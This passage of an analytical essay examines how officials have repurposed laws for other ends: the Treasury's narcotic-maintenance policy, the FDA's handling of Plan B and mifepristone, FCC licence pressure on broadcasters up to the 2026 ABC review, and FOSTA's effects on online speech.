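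The Supreme Court at first rebuked the Treasury for trying to stop doctors from prescribing to addicts. On March 3, 1919, it sided with the Treasury by five votes to four, in a case with facts very unfavorable to doctors. Webb, a Memphis physician, sold morphine prescriptions for 50 cents each and wrote more than 4,000 of them in 11 months. He gave one customer ten at once, each in a different false name. The druggist who worked with him bought 30 times as much morphine as an average competitor.

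Instead of asking the justices about those facts, the appeals court asked whether a doctor's order for morphine counts as a prescription if it is meant to keep a habitual user comfortable and not to attempt a cure. That question covered an honest doctor with one patient as well as Webb. Justice William Day answered in one sentence that calling such an order a prescription would be "so plain a perversion of meaning" that it needed no discussion. Courtwright thinks the ruling would very probably have gone the other way if the case had involved a reputable doctor who prescribed small amounts.

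Cities then opened clinics to supply narcotics to people whose doctors had stopped prescribing them. Courtwright counts 35 clinics, and the Council on Mental Health's *Report on Narcotic Addiction* (1957) counts about 44. Treasury agents had suggested some of them, but the Treasury came to see the clinics as undermining enforcement and closed them all through inspections, threats and legal pressure. The last, in Shreveport, Louisiana, stopped providing maintenance doses in February 1923.

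In 1925 the Supreme Court heard the case of a reputable doctor, Charles Linder of Spokane, who had given one tablet of morphine and three of cocaine to an addicted woman working as an informer. The Court unanimously reversed his conviction. Justice James McReynolds, who had dissented in Webb's case, wrote that the act "says nothing of 'addicts'" and that a doctor could in good faith relieve an addicted patient with a small dose. He limited the 1919 ruling to cases with facts like Webb's. He reasoned that because the act was a tax, the Constitution let officials regulate medicine under it only as far as they needed to collect the tax.

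Linder's victory changed little outside the courtroom. According to Courtwright, the Treasury's Prohibition Unit kept treating the Webb decision as the law. A doctor who expected to win at trial still risked legal fees and a damaged reputation, and most doctors did not much like treating addicts anyway. The policy against maintenance lasted more than 40 years.

The question about authority has the clearest answer here of the four used to judge a case of repurposing. The federal government had no other power over medical practice, so the Treasury could not have banned maintenance without the exemption's wording. The act's stated aim was revenue, though its supporters were also known to want narcotics confined to medical channels. This was a pure case of conversion, because officials used the act to forbid a treatment, which went well beyond both aims.

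The Treasury openly opposed maintenance, so its policy is harder to call a pretext. Its motive remains unproven. Officials may have believed that maintenance was bad medicine, or they may have disliked the patients. Courtwright reports that officers often quietly let older people who had become addicted through medical treatment continue maintenance, while they pursued doctors who supplied younger users from the slums and the underworld. That looks like enforcement by social class, but an official who cared only about public health might have made the same distinction, because the older patients were also ill and were not introducing anyone else to the drugs.

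### Plan B and the word "safe"

Plan B is an emergency contraceptive that works best within 24 hours of sex and may still work within 72. A woman who must first find a doctor can easily lose much of that time. The FDA approved Plan B as a prescription drug in 1999, and in 2001 campaigners petitioned the agency to let pharmacies and shops sell it without a prescription. The legal test was whether consumers could use the drug safely and effectively on their own.

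In *Tummino v. Hamburg* (2013), Edward Korman, a federal judge in New York, described how the government had applied that test over 12 years. In December 2003 the FDA's outside advisers voted 23 to 4 for sale without age limits and unanimously agreed that the drug was safe for nonprescription use. The agency refused, though it had not rejected its advisers' view on such a change in ten years. In 2006 it allowed sales without a prescription to women aged 18 and over. Korman ruled in 2009 that the FDA had bowed to pressure from George W. Bush's White House. He lowered the age to 17 and sent the rest of the decision back to the agency, partly because he thought he could trust the leaders whom the new president had nominated to run it.

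Those leaders did reach a different view. In December 2011 Commissioner Margaret Hamburg announced that she and her staff had found Plan B One-Step, a single-pill version, safe and effective for nonprescription use by all females who could become pregnant. But Health Secretary Kathleen Sebelius ordered her to reject the application. According to a newspaper report that Korman quotes, no cabinet member had ever publicly overruled the FDA in this way.

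Sebelius argued, plausibly, that about a tenth of girls can become pregnant by age 11.1, that younger girls think and behave differently from older ones, and that the manufacturer's studies did not cover every age. President Barack Obama publicly agreed with her.

Korman tested this explanation against how the FDA treated other drugs. The agency had excused the manufacturer from enrolling a minimum number of 11- to 13-year-olds. It let shops sell Alli, a diet pill meant only for adults, with a warning on the label and no age check, though teenagers worried about their weight were likely to buy it. Sebelius also gave no reason for keeping the prescription rule for girls aged 13 to 16, whose ability to use the drug she had not questioned.

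The numbers also weakened her argument. Korman estimated that fewer than 200,000 girls aged 11 in the country could become pregnant, and that fewer than 3 percent of girls under 13 were sexually active. If that rate held for this group, the concern applied to fewer than 6,000 girls. By comparison, 12 percent of people over 16 had trouble reading documents such as drug labels, but nobody had proposed moving aspirin behind the counter to protect them.

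The dispute involved two meanings of "safe". In a 1974 case about methadone, the FDA had argued that a safe drug was one secure from misuse. The court held that the word covered only the drug's own safety when people used it as intended. The wider meaning would let officials restrict a harmless drug because they disliked what people might do with it. John Jenkins, who ran the FDA's Office of New Drugs, had made a similar point about Plan B years before Sebelius intervened. He wrote that young adolescents' immaturity affected their decisions about sex more than their ability to follow the instructions.

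Korman called Sebelius's motive "obviously political", but he inferred this from the approaching election, press reports and doctors' opinions, including an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that called the pill "more dangerous to politicians than to adolescent girls". Sebelius had filed no sworn statement about her reasons. She may have sincerely believed that a cabinet member should answer for a decision about children. His ruling would stand even then, because he also found her reasons too weak to justify the decision, whatever her motive.

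Judge Korman ordered the FDA to allow sales without a prescription or age limit within 30 days. The government appealed, arguing that public confidence would suffer if a judge approved a drug in the agency's place, according to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in drug regulation. Korman replied that he was upholding the FDA's own judgment. In June 2013 the government dropped its appeal, and the agency approved Plan B One-Step for sale to all ages.

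Of the three cases, this is the strongest example of repurposing. The law was meant to let people buy drugs that they could use safely without a doctor, but two administrations used it to restrict a contraceptive pill that the FDA's experts thought met that test. Only the drug statute gave them the authority to keep the pill off open shelves. Coalitional drift is a poor explanation, because a Republican White House and a Democratic health secretary did much the same thing. Both apparently saw a political risk in selling contraceptives to teenagers.

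### How the rules for mifepristone changed

Mifepristone, taken with a second drug, misoprostol, ends an early pregnancy. The combination is now the most common method of abortion in the United States. The FDA approved mifepristone in 2000 under a regulation for drugs that need restrictions on distribution. In the Plan B litigation, the agency said it restricted mifepristone because the drug causes bleeding that in some cases only surgery can stop. The restrictions became a REMS program after Congress created such programs in 2007.

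| Year | What the FDA did |
|---|---|
| 2000 | Approved use through 49 days of pregnancy, with three visits and a supply directly from a doctor |
| 2011 | Approved a formal REMS that kept most of the restrictions |
| 2016 | Extended use to 70 days, cut the dose and the visits, let nurses and other professionals prescribe, and stopped requiring prescribers to report serious harms other than deaths |
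| 2021 | Stopped enforcing in-person dispensing during the pandemic, then decided to drop it permanently |
| 2023 | Made that change final and let certified pharmacies dispense the drug, including by mail |

Supporters and opponents of abortion both accuse the FDA of letting politics decide its rules on mifepristone. Supporters argue that the evidence no longer supports the restrictions. By the end of 2022, the FDA had received reports of 32 deaths among about 5.9 million users, or roughly one in 184,000, and it could not say with certainty that the drug had caused them. According to the drug's label, fewer than 0.5 percent of patients in clinical studies had serious adverse reactions. If those figures are right, mifepristone is safer than many drugs that any pharmacy can dispense without special certification.

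Some of the remaining rules also seem to achieve little. Patients must still sign an agreement form that explains the treatment and its risks. RAPS's *Mifepristone study highlights need for more transparency, data collection* describes a randomized trial in which some patients took a knowledge test after reading and signing the form and others took it beforehand. The two groups did equally well. A rule that burdens patients without teaching them anything can suggest another purpose, though it could also be an old precaution that nobody has removed.

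Opponents say that the FDA loosened the rules for political reasons, in 2016 under Obama and from 2021 under Joe Biden. They note that the agency stopped requiring prescribers to report nonfatal harms in 2016, then five years later cited the small number of reported harms as a reason to stop requiring in-person dispensing. The agency also relied on published studies of mailed pills, though it conceded that these were not enough on their own to prove that mailing was safe. This is a weakness in the agency's reasoning, but it doesn't show that anyone wanted fewer reports, and manufacturers still had to pass on those they received.

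The opponents' main figure for serious adverse events is much higher than the label's. In April 2025 the Ethics and Public Policy Center, a conservative think tank, analyzed insurance claims for 865,727 abortions with mifepristone and reported that 10.93 percent of the women had a serious adverse event within 45 days. Critics replied that the count included many emergency-room visits and follow-up procedures that did not indicate a serious injury, and that outside researchers could not check the data.

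Much of the gap between 0.5 and 11 percent may come from how "serious" is defined. In an invented example of 1,000 patients, five need a transfusion or hospital treatment for an infection, 40 need a procedure to complete the abortion, and another 60 go to an emergency room because they are worried about bleeding and then go home. A researcher who counts only the first five reports a rate of 0.5 percent, and one who counts all 105 reports 10.5 percent.

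Neither rate shows whether a woman is safer if she collects the pill in person. Testing that requires comparing similar patients who got the drug in different ways. A high rate of harm would not justify the in-person rule if mailed pills had the same rate, and the two methods could still differ in safety even if the rate were low.

### The lawsuits and the review of 2025 and 2026

Doctors who opposed abortion challenged the FDA's 2016 and 2021 changes to its mifepristone rules, and the case reached the Supreme Court. In June 2024 the justices unanimously held that the doctors lacked standing, the legal right to sue, which requires that plaintiffs be harmed themselves. The doctors did not prescribe mifepristone, and nobody was forcing them to. The Court therefore did not decide whether the FDA had good reasons for loosening the rules.

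Donald Trump's return to the White House in 2025 gave opponents of the abortion pill another way to seek restrictions. Anti-abortion groups and their allies in Congress pressed the administration to act, and Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. ordered a new review (Perrone, 2026, *FDA says its safety review of abortion pill will continue into next year*). In June 2026, health experts quoted by Scientific American warned that the review could skip over established science (Mogensen, 2026, *FDA just launched a study on the abortion pill*).

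Louisiana sued to bring back in-person dispensing of mifepristone, arguing in part that mailed pills undermine the state's abortion ban. That argument isn't about the drug's safety, though it may be a good reason for Louisiana to object. The state has also made safety claims, which Henderson (2026) considers misleading in *FDA Lawyer Leaves Door Wide Open for Mifepristone Restrictions*. Henderson also noted that the government's lawyer avoided saying whether the drug should stay available through remote consultations.

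In April 2026 a federal judge refused Louisiana's request for immediate restrictions and put the case on hold until the FDA finished its review. The state appealed. In July the FDA joined the drug's makers in opposing the restrictions, arguing that they would disrupt the review and "threaten chaos" (Law360, *FDA, Drugmakers Urge 5th Circ. To Allow Abortion Pill By Mail*). At a hearing in September the appeals judges questioned whether Louisiana had standing. The Supreme Court has blocked any change until the case comes back to it, so as of early December 2026 patients can still get the abortion pill by mail where state law allows.

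People who want fewer restrictions have done better in court. Federal judges in Hawaii, in October 2025, and Virginia, in July 2026, ordered the FDA to reconsider its 2023 decision on mifepristone. The FDA's *Federal Defendants' Status Report* (2026), filed in Louisiana's case on October 7, lists what the orders require. The agency must compare mifepristone with certain drugs of similar risk, consider more of the published research, and apply factors in the REMS statute that it had not previously thought it needed to weigh when changing a program. If it considers imposing the strict kind of condition, it must also consider the views of patients, doctors and pharmacists.

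In the same filing, the FDA says its new study uses health records from Sentinel, a network of databases, to compare about 100,000 women who took mifepristone with about 100,000 in a comparison group, adjusting for differences between them. One comparison is with women who had surgical abortions. The FDA is also running a data-mining program to search for unexpected harms. The agency expects results by mid-December 2026 and a report no later than March 2027, after which it will decide whether to change the rules.

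A study of this size can provide good evidence about common complications. If 0.5 percent of patients had a serious reaction, there would be about 500 cases among the women who took mifepristone, enough to detect a fairly modest difference. The study would provide almost no evidence about deaths, because the rate in the FDA's reports implies only about 0.5 deaths in that group. A comparison with surgery, however well the agency does it, can't show whether in-person dispensing makes the pill safer.

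Outsiders cannot yet establish the FDA's motive for this review. Critics think the agency is looking for an excuse to restrict the abortion pill, because opponents of abortion demanded the review and the agency had repeatedly found the drug safe. But the FDA has defended the current rules in court, and its timetable angered Americans United for Life, an anti-abortion group, which accused the administration of lacking "true leadership". If the agency had already decided to restrict the pill, it could have moved faster, though it may be waiting for a study that would make the restriction easier to defend.

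The same uncertainty applies to the FDA's mifepristone decisions of 2016, 2021 and 2023. Congress created REMS to ensure that a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. The federal limits on who may dispense mifepristone depend on that program, though state abortion bans do not. Each side can give an account in which the FDA served a political ally, and each can point to a gap in the agency's reasoning, but neither has produced evidence comparable to the Plan B case, in which the agency's experts were openly overruled.

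Korman's method would help here because it examines whether the evidence supports the rule before considering motive. If the FDA brings back in-person dispensing because pills cause more bleeding than surgery, its evidence will not support its rule. If it finds that women who receive the drug by mail have more serious complications than similar women who collect it in person, and it treats other drugs with a comparable difference the same way, the charge of pretext becomes much weaker. A decision to keep the present rules would need the same scrutiny, including the requirement for a signed form from which patients appear to learn nothing.

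## Broadcast licences used to influence political speech

Broadcasting regulators can influence politics more directly than drug regulators can, because the companies they license report on the government. American radio licensing began partly as a safety measure. When the Titanic sank in April 1912, the radio operator on a nearby ship had switched off his set for the night, and amateur transmissions interfered with messages about the rescue. That August, Congress passed a law that required transmitters to have a federal license, reserved wavelengths for ships and the navy, and gave distress calls priority.

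The Radio Act of 1912 did not let officials turn applicants away. In 1926 a court ruled that they could not hold stations to assigned frequencies either, and broadcasters began to change frequency and raise power as they liked, often interfering with each other's signals. The Radio Act of 1927 therefore created a commission to choose among applicants and license stations that served the "public convenience, interest, or necessity", a phrase borrowed from the regulation of railroads and utilities. The Communications Act of 1934 gave the same test to the new Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which still applies it when it grants or renews a licence.

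Regulators can prevent interference without judging programs. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1959 that the government could have sold frequencies much as it sells land. Both acts also prohibited censorship. But a commission with more applicants than frequencies had to choose among the applicants, and their programs were an obvious thing to compare.

In 1930 the commission refused to renew the license of John Brinkley, a Kansas doctor who prescribed his own medicines over the air to listeners he had never examined. The next year it closed the station of Robert Shuler, a Los Angeles minister who attacked Catholics and Jews and also accused city officials of corruption. An appeals court upheld both decisions, reasoning that considering past programs at renewal is not censorship. Brinkley was a danger to his listeners' health, so his case was close to ordinary safety regulation. Shuler's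 broadcasts also did harm, but some of his targets were people in power, and the commission closed his station under a law passed less than five years earlier to stop radio interference.

### Why a threat can be enough

The FCC has very rarely taken away a license over what a station broadcast, but it can influence programs without doing so. Suppose a station is worth $500 million and earns $5 million a year from a program that makes fun of the president. If the owner thinks that keeping the program for another year adds two percentage points to the risk of losing the license, the expected loss is $10 million, twice what the program earns. A cautious owner would drop the program, even though the station would almost certainly keep its license.

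An official who makes such a threat may never have to defend it, because if the owner gives in, there is no order for a court to review. An owner who resists faces legal bills at once, and the official can let the matter drag on. Companies that want to buy or sell stations are in an even weaker position, because the FCC must approve licence transfers under the same public-interest standard, and delay alone can ruin a merger.

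### The Fairness Doctrine and right-wing radio

In 1949 the FCC adopted what became known as the Fairness Doctrine, which required stations to cover controversial public issues and give listeners contrasting views on them. By the early 1960s conservative preachers such as Billy James Hargis and Carl McIntire were buying time on hundreds of mostly small stations. In 1963 the FCC ruled that a station that had sold time to one side might have to give the other side free time, so a complaint could now cost a station money.

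*The Good Guys, the Bad Guys and the First Amendment* (1975), by former CBS News president Fred Friendly, describes how Democratic operatives demanded free airtime from broadcasters. The demands began in 1963, when supporters of President John F. Kennedy's nuclear test ban treaty sought time to answer its critics. The Democratic National Committee then backed a wider effort for the 1964 election, whose organizers reported sending 1,035 letters to stations and winning 1,678 hours of free time. Bill Ruder, who had been an assistant secretary of commerce under Kennedy, told Friendly that the strategy was to "challenge and harass" right-wing broadcasters until they found it too expensive to continue.

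The evidence of motive is unusually good because it comes from the organizers' own reports and from interviews with people who had little reason to invent it. The evidence of effect is weaker. The organizers counted the letters and hours themselves, and free time for a reply is exactly what the doctrine promised. Nobody counted how many stations dropped conservative programs to avoid the trouble, which matters most for judging the effect.

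The operatives also had no official power over radio. They used a right to complain that was open to anyone. A station could have ignored a political party's letter if the party had been unable to complain to the FCC.

In November 1964 a station in Red Lion, Pennsylvania, carried a broadcast in which Hargis attacked Fred Cook, the author of a critical book about the Republican candidate, Barry Goldwater. Hargis claimed that a newspaper had fired Cook for making false charges against officials. Cook asked for free time to reply, the station refused, and the FCC sided with Cook. In June 1969 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the FCC. The justices reasoned that the government may require licence holders to share their frequencies because there are too few for everyone who wants one.

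The station had warned that such duties would lead broadcasters to avoid controversy altogether. Justice Byron White agreed that this would be serious but thought it speculative. He did not know that Democratic operatives had been trying to produce that result, or that the party's committee had helped Cook with his research on right-wing radio. Friendly published his findings six years later. Cook had a genuine grievance regardless of who had helped him, but the Court had judged the rule as written, without evidence of how people were using it.

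### Pressure from the Nixon White House

In October 1969 Jeb Magruder, an aide to Richard Nixon, counted 21 requests from the president in about 30 days for action against coverage he considered unfair. Magruder suggested that it would be more effective to have the FCC monitor the networks and to threaten them with antitrust and tax investigations. Charles Colson, another aide, visited the heads of the networks in 1970 and reported that the harder he pressed them, the more accommodating they became. In September 1972 Nixon said on a White House recording that the Washington Post, which was investigating the Watergate burglary, would have "damnable, damnable problems" renewing its television licences.

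Within months, groups that included associates of Nixon challenged the licenses of the Post's two Florida stations. The company's publisher, Katharine Graham, wrote in *Personal History* (1997) that the challenges cost more than $1 million in legal fees and that the share price fell by more than half. The FCC eventually renewed both licenses, and no document has shown that the White House organized the challenges.

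Nixon's motive is clear, but whether he succeeded is less certain. The Post continued its investigation. CBS shortened the second part of a long Watergate report in October 1972 after Colson complained to the company's chairman, William Paley, though Paley also had his own editorial objections. Colson may also have exaggerated how nervous the executives were, since he was reporting his own success to his superiors.

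### The repeal of 1987

The FCC concluded in 1985 that the Fairness Doctrine discouraged stations from covering controversial subjects. Congress passed a bill in 1987 to write the doctrine into law, but President Ronald Reagan vetoed it, and the commission abolished the doctrine that August.

Hazlett and Sosa (1997), in *Was the Fairness Doctrine a "Chilling Effect"?*, found that the share of AM stations with news, talk and similar formats rose from about 7 percent in 1987 to about 28 percent in 1995, as one would expect if the Fairness Doctrine had been holding such programs back. But music was moving to FM in the same years, so AM stations needed other programs, and satellites had made national talk shows cheap to distribute. Repeal of the doctrine probably helped talk radio grow, but the figures can't show by how much.

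After the repeal, the FCC kept the public-interest standard and its policy against deliberate news distortion. The equal-time rule, which Congress wrote, still requires a station that gives time to one candidate to offer the same to opponents. Appearances on genuine news programs are exempt.

### New inquiries in 2025

Brendan Carr became chairman of the FCC in January 2025, when Donald Trump returned to office. The departing Democratic chair, Jessica Rosenworcel, had just dismissed four challenges to television stations over their political content. Carr revived three of them within days. The challengers in those cases accused ABC of favoring Kamala Harris when it moderated a presidential debate, CBS of distorting an interview with her, and NBC of giving her time without offering Trump the same. Carr did not revive the fourth, against Fox's station in Philadelphia. The group behind that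 challenge wants the full commission to review the dismissal, and in October 2026 an appeals court ordered the FCC to respond to the group, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Tells FCC To Respond In Fox Philly License Case*.

The CBS inquiry shows how an investigation can matter without reaching a conclusion. The network's parent, Paramount, needed the FCC's approval for a merger. In July 2025 it paid $16 million to settle Trump's own lawsuit over the Harris interview, and the FCC approved the merger later that month. The timing suggests a link, but Paramount might have settled for other reasons. The link is clearer in some of the FCC's merger conditions. TV Tech's *FCC Orders Early Review of ABC-Owned Broadcast Station Licenses* reports that Paramount, Verizon, AT&T and others agreed to give up diversity programs to get their deals approved.

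In September 2025 Carr pressed companies to act on Jimmy Kimmel, an ABC comedian who had made remarks about the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. "We can do this the easy way or the hard way," Carr said in an interview, adding that there would otherwise be more work for the FCC. Within hours Nexstar, a station owner that needed FCC approval to buy its rival Tegna, said it would stop carrying Kimmel's program. ABC suspended the program the same day and brought it back within a week. The FCC had issued no order that could be appealed.

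The next dispute, over equal time, began in January 2026, when the FCC's staff warned broadcasters not to assume that talk shows counted as news programs. The agency then pursued *The View*, an ABC morning program whose hosts often criticize Trump.

### The order against ABC's stations

On April 27, 2026, Trump told ABC to fire Kimmel over a joke about the president and the first lady. The next day, the FCC's Media Bureau issued a two-page order giving the eight stations that ABC owns 30 days to apply to renew their licenses (Bloomberg Government, *FCC Plans Early Review of ABC Licenses After Kimmel Flap*, 2026).

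None of the licenses was due to expire before December 2028, and the Philadelphia license ran until August 2031. On average they had four years and three months left. ABC's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) states that the FCC had gone more than half a century without demanding an early renewal application until the day before this order. It had never demanded one from all of a network's own stations at once.

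The FCC said in its *Order* (2026) that it was investigating whether ABC's parent company, Disney, had broken the agency's rules against discrimination, a reason that had nothing to do with Kimmel. The FCC's *Defendants' Combined Motion to Dismiss, Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Relief* (2026) makes the argument most fully. Carr had told Disney about the investigation in March 2025, six months before his remarks on Kimmel, citing reports that ABC had used racial quotas in choosing writers and crews and had tied executives' bonuses to diversity goals. Disney answered a second set of questions on April 21, 2026, and FCC staff found the answers badly deficient. A long-standing rule lets the FCC call for early renewal when it considers this "essential to the proper conduct of a hearing or investigation". The agency expected to learn more from the renewal process because it is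 public and can lead to a hearing with evidence.

Parts of this argument are persuasive. Intentional job discrimination is a recognized ground for refusing to renew a licence, and an inquiry that began in March 2025 can't have been a response to a joke in April 2026. The FCC also opened similar investigations into Comcast, which owned NBC. The stations could keep broadcasting throughout the process, including any appeal.

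But even an honest investigation would not explain why the FCC chose this unusual tool. Free Press, an advocacy group that opposed the review, pointed out that the FCC had not called in the licenses of Sinclair, a broadcaster that had recently paid $100,000 to settle a federal race discrimination case. WABC-TV, ABC's New York station, objected that the FCC had never stated when a diversity program breaks its rules. TechFreedom (2026), a technology policy group, argued that if the agency had evidence of discrimination, it should bring an ordinary enforcement case. FCC staff did set out their complaints about Disney's answers in an 11-page document, but they sent it to Disney on May 15, more than two weeks after the order.

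The review also spread beyond employment. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press noted that conservative groups asked the FCC to refuse renewal because of ABC's alleged political bias. On July 16, ABC decided not to broadcast a speech by Trump live on its main network. During the speech, Trump called for ABC and NBC to lose their licenses, and Carr later confirmed that the review would take ABC's decision into account. Whether a network carries a speech has no bearing on whether it discriminates against its employees, so Carr's confirmation is the strongest evidence that the stated reason for the review was at least incomplete. Unlike Nixon's remarks about the Post, this evidence was public from the start.

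In the same episode, ABC's lawyers wrote that the network had considered the risk of retaliation and then streamed the speech on its online news channel, which it would not ordinarily have done. ABC had an interest in appearing intimidated, but it also had some reason not to admit that a threat had affected its news judgment.

### The lawsuit and the injunction

ABC and Disney sued on August 18, 2026, arguing that the FCC was punishing them for protected speech. They also argued that the review could only harm them, because the law did not let the agency grant renewals so early, though it could still refuse them or leave the case open for years. The FCC answered that it would grant the applications if the stations met the legal test.

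The FCC's main procedural argument was that Congress had sent challenges to its decisions to the appeals courts, which normally wait for a final order. This rule usually makes sense because it prevents companies from interrupting every investigation with a lawsuit. But when the proceeding itself punishes a company, waiting for a final order means that help comes only after the pressure has had its effect. The FCC replied that ABC could ask an appeals court to act if the agency delayed unreasonably. That would speed up the decision, but it would not address the claim that the review should never have begun.

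To win a retaliation claim, ABC had to show that its speech was protected, that the FCC's action would discourage a person of "ordinary firmness" from speaking again, and that the agency would not have acted without the retaliatory motive. The FCC doubted that a company with revenue of $94 billion would be so easily discouraged. It also quoted the *Red Lion* ruling, in which the Supreme Court held that nobody has a constitutional right to a broadcast license. That is true but doesn't settle the case, because the government may not punish speech by taking away a benefit, even one it didn't have to grant. For example, a city may not cancel the food stall permits of people who criticize the mayor.

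On November 25 Judge Loren AliKhan, a federal trial judge in Washington, ruled mostly for ABC. She rejected the FCC's request to dismiss the case (Lindsay 2026, *Judge Halts ABC Early License Renewal Order, Spikes FCC Lawsuit Dismissal Effort*) and stopped the early review while the lawsuit continues. She thought ABC was likely to win and wrote that it was "not a close case". She considered the possible loss of the licenses serious enough to silence a broadcaster of ordinary firmness (quoted in Reason 2026, *A federal judge blocks the FCC's review of ABC's licenses*). On motive, she relied heavily on timing, writing that it was "no coincidence" that the order came the day after Trump's complaint, against a background of what she called "call-and-response" between the two men (quoted in Commander 2026, *Judge blocks FCC review of ABC licenses as commissioner praises ruling*).

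The timing alone would be weak evidence, because Disney's disputed answers had arrived only a week before the order, and an official angry about them might have acted on April 28 anyway. The evidence is much stronger when combined with three other facts: Carr had earlier made a threat over Kimmel, the agency had not used this power for half a century, and Trump's speech was later added to the review.

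ABC also asked AliKhan to prohibit "any actions, formal or informal" by which the FCC might try to influence its editorial decisions. She declined because ABC had not specified what the future threats might be, according to Kunzelman and Bedayn in *Judge blocks FCC push for early license review for ABC*. Her refusal is understandable, since a judge can hardly enforce an order against unknown conduct. But informal pressure took Kimmel off the air in 2025, and the injunction does not prevent Carr from giving another interview like the one he gave then. It also does not settle the dispute over *The View* or stop the ordinary renewals that begin in 2028.

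The ruling is also preliminary. *FCC Chairman Carr Remains Defiant Despite Court Loss* (Butts, 2026) reports that an FCC spokesperson called the ruling "wrong on the facts and wrong on the law" and that Carr has announced an appeal. ABC's stations had by then spent nearly seven months under review. A network owned by Disney can withstand that, but a small station might have given in much sooner.

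### A fixed limit and a case-by-case test

The rules on who may own stations let the FCC reward a broadcaster as well as punish one. For more than two decades, a company's stations could reach no more than 39 percent of American households with television. The limit was meant to protect a diversity of voices, not safety, but it is useful for comparing a fixed numerical limit with a regulator's judgment. According to Brookings' *The Trump FCC's regulatory guile* (2026), a commentary very critical of Carr, Congress set the limit at 35 percent in 1996, the FCC raised it to 45 in 2003, and Congress fixed it at 39 the next year.

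On August 6, 2026, the FCC voted two to one to abolish the cap and judge each deal individually. It argued that broadcasters losing business to online streaming need to grow to pay for local news. That argument is reasonable, and a limit set in 2004 may well be out of date. But the same argument would support a higher cap, and it is not a reason for officials to choose which companies may grow.

Nexstar's purchase of Tegna would create a company that reaches about 80 percent of households, more than twice the cap. Under the cap, an official who wants to approve the deal has to justify exceeding the limit. Under the new test, the official can approve this deal and refuse an equally large one by a company whose news programs annoy the president, citing the public interest both times. Trump had endorsed the Nexstar deal as competition for "the Fake News National TV Networks", and Carr replied,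 "Let's get it done."

Even the fixed cap did not stop the FCC from helping Nexstar, because the Media Bureau waived it for the company months before the commission abolished it. The FCC could also change how it measured a company's reach. For much of the time the cap was in force, the FCC counted only half of the households reached by UHF stations, so a company with only UHF stations could reach 78 percent of the country and still comply. Nexstar and Tegna's combined reach of 80 percent would have exceeded the limit even by that method.

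A federal court in California halted the merger in April 2026. Commissioner Anna Gomez, the FCC's only Democrat, welcomed the decision in the FCC's *Gomez Applauds Court Ruling Halting Unlawful Nexstar-TEGNA Merger* (2026). Opponents of the August vote to abolish the cap plan to ask another court whether the FCC had the power to do so. In 2004 Congress excluded the 39 percent cap from the agency's regular reviews of its ownership rules. Carr thinks this stops the FCC from changing the cap during those reviews but leaves it free to do so at any other time. His critics think Congress meant to take the decision away from the agency. If Carr is right, the cap never restrained the FCC much, because any two of its three current commissioners could remove it.

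## Child-safety and anti-trafficking laws used to control other online content

A website doesn't need a license, so officials who dislike its content can't threaten to withhold a renewal, but a legislature can make the company that runs it liable for harm its users cause. If the law defines that harm vaguely, a cautious company will remove lawful posts along with unlawful ones. A government can also order internet providers to block one category of material, such as images of child abuse, and add other categories once the blocking system is running.

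Most child-safety and anti-trafficking laws respond to terrible harm that children have suffered, so they are hard to oppose, and weakening them can do real damage.

### FOSTA and the sites that closed

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 generally prevents people from suing a website over what its users post. In 2016 a federal appeals court ruled that it barred a suit against Backpage, the largest American site for sex ads, by three young women who said that traffickers had used the site's ads to sell them for sex as teenagers. The court said their circumstances "evoke outrage" but ruled that only Congress could help them. Senate investigators later found that Backpage had deleted words suggesting that a person was underage and then published the ads.

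Congress responded in April 2018 with the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA, also called FOSTA-SESTA after a related Senate bill). The act removed Section 230's protection against trafficking victims' lawsuits and some state prosecutions. It also made it a federal crime to run a website with intent to "promote or facilitate the prostitution of another person". The maximum sentence is 10 years, or 25 if the operator promotes the prostitution of five or more people or recklessly contributes to sex trafficking.

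The new crime covered prostitution, not just the sex trafficking named in the act's title. Sex trafficking involves children, or adults made to sell sex by force, fraud or coercion. Prostitution also includes sales by consenting adults, which are illegal in every state except Nevada but which many people consider a different problem. Congress also left "facilitate" undefined. A forum where sex workers warn each other about violent clients arguably makes prostitution easier, so its owner had reason to fear prosecution.

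Craigslist, a classified ads site, closed its personals section within two days of the Senate's vote, before the president had signed the bill. It said it "can't take such risk without jeopardizing all our other services". Most people used the section to look for dates, which was legal. Eric Koszyk, a licensed massage therapist in Oregon, could no longer advertise on Craigslist either, and joined a lawsuit against the act.

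Brookings' *Children's online safety laws are failing LGBTQ+ youth* (2025) adds that Reddit closed forums where sex workers discussed safety and that Tumblr banned adult content, using a filter that also caught art, educational material and pictures of socks. Tumblr is a weaker example because it had another strong reason to act. Apple had removed its app from the App Store over child sexual abuse images shortly before Tumblr announced the ban in December 2018.

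In 2023 a federal appeals court upheld FOSTA by reading it narrowly. The judges held that the new crime covered aiding and abetting prostitution, but not discussing it or arguing for legalizing it. Under that reading, sites had removed a lot of legal material. The ruling came five years after the closures and didn't require any site to reopen.

### How prosecutors used the law

FOSTA required the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, to report on the money victims recovered. GAO's *Sex Trafficking* (2021) found that by March 2021 prosecutors had used the new crime in one case. No court had awarded damages under it, and a judge had dismissed the only civil claim. Justice Department officials said the law was fairly new and that older criminal statutes had worked well.

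The Backpage case supports their second reason. Federal authorities seized the site on April 6, 2018, five days before FOSTA became law. Section 230 had never stopped federal criminal prosecutions, so the government needed no new authority to close the main site Congress was worried about. But closing it could not have given the three women a court hearing on their claims, which was the better argument for the act.

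GAO found that many operators then moved their sites abroad and that buyers and sellers spread across other platforms, which made evidence harder to collect. GAO attributed these changes to the seizure and FOSTA together, so FOSTA's separate effect is unknown.

The single prosecution is poor evidence of the law's effect, because a count of prosecutions leaves out sites that closed out of fear. The law may have both deterred traffickers' websites, as a supporter could argue, and frightened Craigslist into closing a dating section, as a critic could argue.

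In *Erased* (2020), a study for the activist group Hacking//Hustling, Danielle Blunt and Ariel Wolf tried to measure the effect on sex workers. They surveyed 98 online and 38 who worked on the street in Massachusetts. About 72 percent of the online group reported more economic instability after the change, and about a third reported more violence from clients.

The survey's 98 respondents weren't a random sample, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. The researchers recruited through activist and community networks, which probably overrepresented people who already opposed the law. They had no earlier survey for comparison, so they asked respondents to remember how things had been before. Respondents also lost Backpage in the same week that FOSTA passed, so they couldn't easily separate the effects of the two. The survey is good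 evidence that some people were hurt, but it only weakly indicates how many, or whether the law or the loss of Backpage hurt them.

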